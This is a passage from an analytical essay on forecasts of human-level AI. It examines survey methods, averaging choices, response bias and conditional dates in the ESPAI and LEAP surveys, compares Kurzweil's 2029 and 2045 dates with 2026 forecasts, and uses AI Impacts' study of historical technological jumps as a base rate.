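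Effects of this kind can be much larger when the probabilities are small. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an earlier survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among respondents who gave a percentage. When the form asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million.

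### How to average people who disagree

Suppose five researchers give HLMI a 1%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 94% chance of arriving by some year. The mean is 40% and the median is 10%, and neither describes the group well.

The real answers spread almost as widely. When Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL questions, a quarter of researchers give full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter give it more than 60%. For FAOL alone, the probabilities given for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. Readers can miss this disagreement because the charts in the published papers show a narrow band around the average curve. The band represents uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

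Under these conditions, the averaging method matters a lot. With the mean, a minority of respondents can hold down the late part of the forecast. If a quarter of them give FAOL practically no chance for centuries, the average can't rise much above 75% during that time, however sure everyone else is. The mean forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are, so it produces a more confident forecast, with less weight on very early and very late dates.

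Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. A few people entered enormous numbers, so the mean number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, although the median was 20. For FAOL the mean was 784,000 years.

Statisticians often recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which is more sensitive to very small probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method without first deciding how much to change those answers.

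His own preferred analysis takes the median and treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question, with equal weight. The result is quite different from the published one:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

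(The FAOL date of 2110 is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

So the same survey can support both "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048". The middle year moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because the FAOL answers are included, since Adamczewski's method gives about the same middle year as the original for each question separately. He has very low confidence that the median is the better average, and moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement.

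One reason for pooling the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that people often report only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) likewise describes its own headline forecast as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL data.

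However, 2073 is a compromise between two groups that answered very differently, not an answer to any question that a researcher saw, and weighting the groups equally is a choice. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already combine people who named years with people who named probabilities, so rejecting pooling in principle would rule out those dates too. That seems right, but it weakens confidence in 2047 at least as much as it supports 2073. His more useful advice is to quote two points on the curve, because a single date hides that the forecast covers most of a century.

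### Who gets asked, and who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts approached in 2023 responded, which implies that it approached roughly 18,500. A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. In principle, this could change the average forecast a lot. For example, if the people who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the other 85% would have said 30%, the average across everyone approached would be 33%.

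Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could look up, but the opinions of people who didn't reply remain unknown. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods adds that the survey's 15% response rate compares well with the 4% of a rival survey of AI researchers, though the rival survey was 53% larger.

Some who did respond were unhappy with the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it. He complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the imagined AI could do and when. His main concern was the questions about human extinction, but vague scenarios are also a problem for forecasts of when AI will arrive.

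Even if every AI researcher surveyed responded, they might not be the right people to ask. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. In all three ESPAI surveys from 2016 to 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, and there is little reason to think both groups' forecasts are equally well informed.

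The gap is even wider between people inside and outside AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs. Anthropic's employees see new models early, and much of their work is the kind that AI does best. Many presumably also chose to work there because they already expected AI to become very powerful.

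Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. LEAP partly addresses this by including superforecasters, and on AGI the two groups nearly agree, with conditional medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the more concrete question of when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Agreement between experts and superforecasters isn't independent confirmation, because they read the same news and, as Todd found, both had recently expected slower progress than occurred.

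Another advantage of LEAP is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. ESPAI recruits a new sample each time, so a change in its results can reflect different respondents as well as changed opinions. In both the first and eighth waves of LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved a great deal, and most individuals' ratings changed by no more than a point.

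### A date with a condition attached

LEAP's 2050 looks like a 50% forecast, but it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks that 80% likely. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

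The overall chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year should be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. ESPAI's 2047 is an unconditional date, so it is comparable to 2057 rather than to LEAP's conditional 2050, and the gap between the surveys is about ten years instead of three.

The product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ann is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but gives it only a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Bob gives it an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance by 2050. Carol gives it a 30% chance before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 90% chance by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, with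 a median of 27%.

The shortcut works if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest. If Ann and Carol swapped answers to the second question, the three overall chances would be 90%, 40% and 6%, and their median would be 40%, as before. Most people who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also expect it late if it does come, so 2057 is likely to be close. To get the exact figure, one would have to do the multiplication for each panelist separately and then take the median.

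### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

LEAP asked panelists for the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen, rather than the year AGI would exist. Psychologists and forecasting researchers use such questions when nobody can settle the answer by measurement. The organisers can still score people against the panel's judgment and reward them for accuracy.

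This method caused a dispute after LEAP's first wave, in 2025. The organisers had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of victory may be 80% or 90%. The problem is clearest when everyone will agree afterwards on what happened. Suppose you think a volcano has a 49% chance of erupting by 2050, and somebody asks what percentage of volcanologists will then say that it has erupted. The most likely percentage is zero, so the questioner couldn't learn from that answer that you think the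 chance of an eruption is 49%.

The original reading is correct if a panelist expects the vote to be unanimous and reports its average value over all possible futures. A 49% chance of 100% agreement then gives an answer of 49%, which is the probability. But the panelist has to know that the organisers want an average, and the vote has to be close to unanimous. Neither is safe to assume for a question about whether progress was "moderate" or "rapid".

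Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended reading each number as the probability that a scenario would best match reality. But in December 2025 the Institute changed its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress was rapid. It made the same correction in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

Bouchard's other complaint was about the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no option for stagnation. Murphy answered that people who expected less than this could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard replied that calling so much progress "slow" might still push people's expectations upwards.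 Without a second version of the question to compare, nobody can tell how large that effect was. (The Institute says that it is testing such effects within LEAP.)

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the mistake about vote shares because panelists directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree. But their answers still depend on when people will recognize AGI. If panelists in 2025 could disagree about whether AI had already reached the slow scenario, they could also spend years arguing over whether a system beats 90% of professionals in *every* desk job. A panelist who expects such an argument should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself. This may be one reason LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's despite the easier target.

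### What respondents expect after human level

ESPAI's questions about sudden progress start from the moment when HLMI exists. They therefore concern the takeoff that follows human-level AI, and can't tell us whether researchers expect a leap on the way there. These are the median answers from 2023, which were the same in 2022:

| After HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
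| AI is vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |

In 2016 the last figure was 50%, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the same 20% and 80% for technological progress. Forecast dates for HLMI moved more than a decade earlier between 2016 and 2023, but expectations about what would follow it barely changed, so researchers don't seem to have come to expect a faster takeoff.

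The question in the second row is close to one about superintelligence. The typical respondent gives a 10% chance that it follows HLMI within two years, about a 50% chance that it takes between two and thirty years, and a 40% chance that it takes longer or never happens. The 10% includes any takeoff of days or weeks. It is still more than a constant yearly chance would imply. If the chance were the same in every year, given that it hadn't happened yet, 60% over thirty years would mean only about 6% in the first two.

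Another question described the intelligence explosion directly. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

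The median answer of an "even chance" reflects a balance between believers and doubters more than a shared opinion. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 21% about even, and 50% unlikely or quite unlikely. The largest single group, 26%, chose the lowest option.

The answers also don't fit together well. A smooth curve through a 20% chance of dramatic acceleration at two years and an 80% chance at thirty passes through about 35% at five years. Yet the median respondent gives an even chance to an argument for a tenfold acceleration in less than five years, which is a more specific and presumably less likely event. Some respondents may have judged whether the argument sounded reasonable rather than whether they expected its conclusion. Grace and colleagues interpret the answers to mean that the median participant didn't overall expect an intelligence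 explosion but took the possibility seriously.

More respondents agreed about the recent past. In 2023, 60% said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. That supports steady acceleration, which is compatible with a gradual or a fast takeoff.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such answers, but cover far fewer people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.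 Company researchers may know more about how much of their work AI already does. But people who expect an intelligence explosion also have an unusually strong reason to join a company where it might start, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the difference in views comes from better information or self-selection.

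## Putting Kurzweil's dates beside the expert forecasts

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is 18 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in a 2023 forecast, and about 28 years earlier than the AGI date implied by the LEAP experts' spring 2026 forecasts. Some well-known forecasters now give an earlier date than Kurzweil for AI overtaking people. The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

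### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors say that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The authors give a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

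These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The authors are calling for an industry-wide pause, so they hope this assumption proves false. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the milestone past 2027 would lower the 35–65% probability to 28–52%.

The group's dates have moved quickly. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave his date as November 2027 and his two co-authors' dates as January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about two years in eight months, so it could easily move again,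 in either direction.

Sentinel, a small forecasting group, forecasts when a harder target will be reached, an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Earlier in 2026 its five forecasters gave medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. The group published the middle one, 2031. Without one of the two 2030 forecasts, the median would have been between 2034 and 2035. By November Sentinel had moved its forecast to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

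The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month, in large part because of how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

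Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These dates are thirteen years apart, but both men agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely. Dates can exaggerate a disagreement because a median doesn't show how a forecaster spreads probability over the years before it.

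Even people who take the 2027 dates seriously often put the odds lower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a bit less than 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano, as relayed by Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

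Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, and its findings provide little evidence about whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to an AI that excels at everything else. People who forecast late dates usually doubt that it would, for instance because data about other kinds of work may be hard to collect, so they could accept all of METR's findings and keep their dates.

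### The dates side by side

Metaculus users fall between these groups. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Nearly 2,000 people had answered, but the review finds the question's definition of AGI odd. One of its four conditions requires general robotic skills, so an AI that could do any desk job might fail. An AI could also meet all four and still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

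The forecasts below are ordered roughly from the easiest target to the hardest. Kurzweil doesn't attach probabilities to his dates, so treating them as the years by which he sees a 50% chance is generous to him. If he is 90% sure of 2029, he disagrees with everyone else much more than you would think from comparing the dates.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | 50% year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
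| Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer that passes a Turing test with two-hour interviews | 2029 | None |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skills | 2033 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job | About 2057 | Most panelists agree that it exists |
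| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | Early 2026, then November | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2031, then about 2028 | No slowdown or catastrophe (early 2026) |
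| Kurzweil | Since 1999 | AI that can do everything any human can | 2029 | None |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None stated |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 | None |
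| Kurzweil | Since 2005 | Humans merged with AI and vastly more intelligent | 2045 | None |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. An AI could outthink every expert and still be unable to fit a kitchen. HLMI has to be able to fit one for less than a fitter charges, but it doesn't have to be much better than the best human at anything. Neither target includes the other, so Sentinel's date and the HLMI date answer different questions and can't be ranked against each other.

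### Comparing forecasts of different things

Some pairs can be compared, though. If any AI that met one definition would also meet a second, the second is the easier target and can't arrive later. So if one forecaster gives the easier target a later date than another gives the harder one, they disagree by at least the gap between the dates. If the easier target has the earlier date, they may not disagree.

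The difference in definitions makes the gap between Kurzweil and LEAP look worse. Kurzweil's AI, which can do everything any human can, would easily outperform LEAP's AGI, yet the panel's date is about 28 years later than his. The panel's cost limit and the wait for panelists to agree might explain some of the gap, but probably not decades of it.

Sentinel is on the other side of him. Its target is harder than Kurzweil's as far as mental work goes, and its November date is a year earlier, so on mental work its forecasters really do expect faster progress than he does. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher doesn't show the same thing, because someone could expect AI to master AI research in 2027 and everything else in 2029. Its forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is a better comparison. Taking the middle of the 35–65% range, the authors give roughly even odds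 to something close to Kurzweil's human-level AI two years before his deadline. (They describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, so it may not be able to fit a kitchen either.)

HLMI is harder than Kurzweil's human-level AI because it also has to be cheaper than human workers. Some of the 18 years between 2029 and 2047 may therefore come from the definition. Suppose the first human-level AI costs ten times as much to run as a person. With computing per dollar doubling every 16 months, the rate in Kurzweil's 2024 figures, a tenfold fall takes

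log₂(10) × 16 months ≈ 53 months

or about four and a half years. Kurzweil's schedule would then put HLMI in 2034, still thirteen years before the researchers' date. Better software would cut the cost sooner and widen the gap again.

The researchers' own answers seem to break the same rule. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. HLMI is a harder target because it must be able to do every task, including that researcher's, yet a straight line through the survey's combined forecast gives it about a 42% chance by 2043, four times as high. As with FAOL, the difference may come from asking about occupations instead of tasks, so what the survey implies about the 2027 forecasts depends heavily on which question is used.

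80,000 Hours cites two groups of superforecasters who both used the four-part Metaculus definition of AGI, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. One group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 when asked in 2022. The other, a team called Samotsvety that follows AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 when asked in 2023. Both had good records on near-term events, so a good record evidently isn't enough to choose between their forecasts. The first group answered before ChatGPT came out, which probably explains some of the difference. Samotsvety's members may also have followed AI closely because they already expected a lot from it.

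### The researchers' odds on 2029 and 2045

Another way to compare the forecasts is to ask what chance other people give Kurzweil's dates. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points rises by two percentage points a year, so for 2029 it gives

10% + 2 × 2% = 14%

The real curve rises a little faster at first, reaching 20% by 2031 in Adamczewski's analysis, so 15% may be a better estimate. The researchers in 2023 considered Kurzweil's first date unlikely but not ridiculous. In early 2026, Metaculus users put the chance at 25%, using their own definition.

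The same line gives a 46% chance of HLMI by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. His date is only two years before the researchers' 50% year for HLMI, but he is predicting much more than they are. He expects people to be a million or a billion times more intelligent by 2045, while HLMI requires only that machines can do all of today's work.

The survey also allows a rough estimate for something closer to what he predicts for 2045. Respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Let f(a) be the chance per year that HLMI arrives in year a, and g(s) the chance that vastly better AI follows within s years. The chance of having such AI by 2045 is then

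P = ∫ f(a) g(2045 − a) da

taken over all arrival years up to 2045. With straight lines between the survey's points, the possibility that HLMI arrives before 2027 contributes about 4 percentage points and the years from 2027 to 2045 about 8. The total is 12%, or roughly one chance in eight. This mixes averages with medians and assumes that the wait after HLMI doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, so it could be off by quite a bit. It also leaves out the merger with machines, which would lower the odds further.

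### How the gap changed from 1999 to 2026

No comparable survey of AI researchers exists for 1999, but Kurzweil's dates weren't unusually early among those published with reasons. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) includes several analyses from the preceding years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that a singularity would occur in 2021. A 1993 analysis gave a date of 2035, and one from 1988 gave 2017 for computers as powerful as the brain, with human-level AI perhaps twenty years later. The list probably favors early dates, because it leaves out arguments that AI is impossible and because people who think a technology is centuries away seldom publish a date for it.

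In later surveys, AI researchers predicted dates well after Kurzweil's. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012–13 gave dates 11 to 21 years after his, even though they were predicting an easier target. For the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, the gap was 32 years in 2016, 31 in 2022 and 18 in 2023. Kurzweil's date didn't change, so the gap narrowed only because the researchers' forecasts moved earlier.

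Forecasts on Metaculus moved further. In 2020 the site's users thought AGI was about fifty years away, around forty years after Kurzweil's date. By early 2025 their median was 2031, only two years after his date, but over the following year it slipped to 2033, which doubled the gap to four years.

The AI Futures Project came to expect AGI sooner than Kurzweil did, but in stages. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when it allows for long delays. In November 2026 their forecasts for 2027 became much stronger, while Kurzweil was still saying 2029.

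LEAP is the main exception. Its implied date of about 2057 is nearly as far from Kurzweil's as the AI researchers' date was in 2022. But the panel answered in the spring, when AI was already approaching its short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. A panelist could discount this, since doing longer programming tasks isn't the same as doing every desk job.

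### Whether this supports his method or only his date

Forecasters have moved towards 2029, but they could all be wrong together, and many of them changed their minds in the same few weeks because of the same report. Even if they are right and Kurzweil's date proves accurate to within a year or two, it would still be unclear how much credit his method deserves.

There is a good case for giving Kurzweil's forecast some weight. He extrapolated hardware trends, and most others who did the same came closer to today's forecasts than the surveys did. Seven of the analyses since 1985 in AI Impacts' list rely largely on hardware trends and imply a particular year, with dates of 2021, 2029, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2040 and 2050 and a median of 2037. Researchers surveyed in 2016 said 2061, so if human-level AI arrives before 2049, the median hardware forecast will have been closer than theirs. Kurzweil was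 also right to warn that people underestimate exponential growth, and Todd gave the same warning two decades later.

However, those seven dates show that the method barely narrows down when human-level AI will arrive. Of the 24 years from 2019 to 2042, 20 fall within two years of at least one of the dates. Whenever human-level AI arrives in that period, someone who extrapolated hardware will probably seem to have predicted it correctly. Earlier attempts did worse. In 1970 Good predicted 1993, give or take a decade, and in 1978 Moravec expected computers to match the brain cheaply within ten years, with thinking machines following immediately if software kept pace. In 2026, we hear more about Kurzweil's date partly because it hasn't passed yet.

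The people who have recently moved towards Kurzweil's date, or past it, also reasoned differently. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated how fast AI research is going and how much of it AI does, and Patel was impressed by AI's mathematics. Neither started, as Kurzweil did, from the price of computing and the number of calculations in a brain. Kurzweil's calculation also relied on a ten-year guess about software. If 2029 proves accurate, it would therefore be stronger evidence for his general habit of trusting exponential trends than for the calculation behind the date.

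The forecasters closest to Kurzweil on 2029 mostly disagree with him about what happens next. Patel expects that once AI matches the best AI researchers, it will make so much progress in a single year that it will equal the best experts in every field soon afterwards. Mowshowitz also thinks superintelligence would follow quickly. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and becomes vastly superhuman in 2030, he will have been right about his most famous date but badly wrong in predicting smooth progress.

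## Estimating how often technologies make sudden jumps

How often other technologies have jumped can help us judge whether AI will improve as smoothly as Kurzweil expects. AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About 14% of all progress in those trends came from such events, and the share for technology in general is probably lower. In the AI trends that AI Impacts and Epoch AI have measured, the largest jump equals about five years of progress.

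### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. The suggestions came from readers, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for abrupt graphs. For each one, the investigation looked for something to measure and for historical data on it. It covers areas as different as bridge spans and deaths from syphilis.

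For each new data point, they worked out how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, then subtracted the time that had actually passed:

size of jump = (gain since the last point / past progress per year) − years since the last point

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a jump.

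AI Impacts calls a jump *moderate* if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and *large* if it is worth at least a hundred. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged it to be a clear break from a well-established trend. Many jumps weren't robust because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to extrapolate from.

| | Ten years or more | Large | Large and robust |
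|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

One event can cause several jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, accounts for three of the 14 large and robust jumps, because AI Impacts tracked tall structures in three overlapping ways.

### Seven thousand years in one bomb

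The first nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosive power of one kilogram of each. Gunpowder, which dates from about the year 800, scores 0.5. The best chemical explosive in 1942 scored 1.85, and the Fat Man bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500.

AI Impacts treats the earlier progress as exponential, so the calculation uses logarithms. The old rate of growth was

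ln(1.85 / 0.5) / (1942 − 800) = 1.31 / 1,142 ≈ 0.00115 per year

or a little over 0.1% a year. The gain from 1942 to the bomb was

ln(4,500 / 1.85) ≈ 7.80

At the old rate, that would have taken 7.80 / 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years. Subtracting the three years that actually passed barely changes the result, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

If the old trend had been a straight line instead, the same data would give a jump of 3.8 million years. The bomb was far ahead of any sensible trend, but the exact number of years doesn't mean much for a jump this big.

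The jump may also disappear if we measure something else. An extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT had cost around $10,500 in 1920. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. This comparison overstates the bomb's relative cost, since the TNT price covers only the explosive. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but it isn't clear that they improved energy per dollar.

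Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests a physical reason for the jump. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and nothing lies in the thousandfold gap between the strongest chemical source and the weakest nuclear one. Engineers therefore couldn't have crossed the gap by building a series of slightly better explosives.

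### What the other jumps had in common

Several of the ten events happened when a steadily improving technology became good enough to do a task that another technology already did. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed ocean liners averaged by 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped by some 350 years' worth of progress, although planes had been getting faster all along.

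Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any plane. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump, which equalled about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

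Other jumps came in things that people didn't care about very much. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. Its owners never filled the holds, and it ran at a loss for years. Ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, though, and measured against that steeper curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (Its designer was Isambard Kingdom Brunel, whose involvement is on Grace's list of conditions that make a jump more likely.)

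The first transatlantic telegraph, also from 1858, sped up short messages but not long ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts' totals support the idea that measures of a technology's side features jump more often than measures of its main purpose. Of 16 trends in product features, such as ship size or building height, 13 had at least one jump and 11 had a large one. Six trends measured something close to what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Two had a jump, and neither jump was large.

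### From past jumps to a base rate for AI

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases, before we consider what is special about this one. The study gives at least three base rates, and they differ greatly when applied to AI.

| Counted by | Share that were large, robust jumps | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.1% | A 2% chance of one in 20 years |
| New data points | 1.4% | A 17% chance of one in 13 new records |
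| Progress made | 14% | A 14% chance that AI reaches human level during one |

Reasoning models set 13 records on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability between September 2024 and June 2026. The yearly rate would have given only a 0.2% chance of a sudden jump in those 21 months, about a hundredth of the 17% given by the rate per record. The estimates differ because many historical trends went decades or centuries without a new record, while AI companies set one every few weeks or months.

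The third rate is the most useful for judging whether human-level AI will arrive in a sudden jump. Human level is a point on the scale, and progress could pass it in small steps or in one large jump. Large jumps are rare, but each covers a long stretch of the scale, so the chance that one of them includes a given point is much higher than we would expect from the yearly rate.

Still, 14% is probably too high, because AI Impacts deliberately searched for jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common they are in similar trends. Nobody knows how far to reduce the figure, because nobody has studied a random sample of technologies in the same way. If jumps accounted for half as much progress in such a sample, the figure would be 7%. On the other hand, Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. AI Impacts had called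 the base rate "extremely low" on an earlier page, written when it had verified about five jumps.

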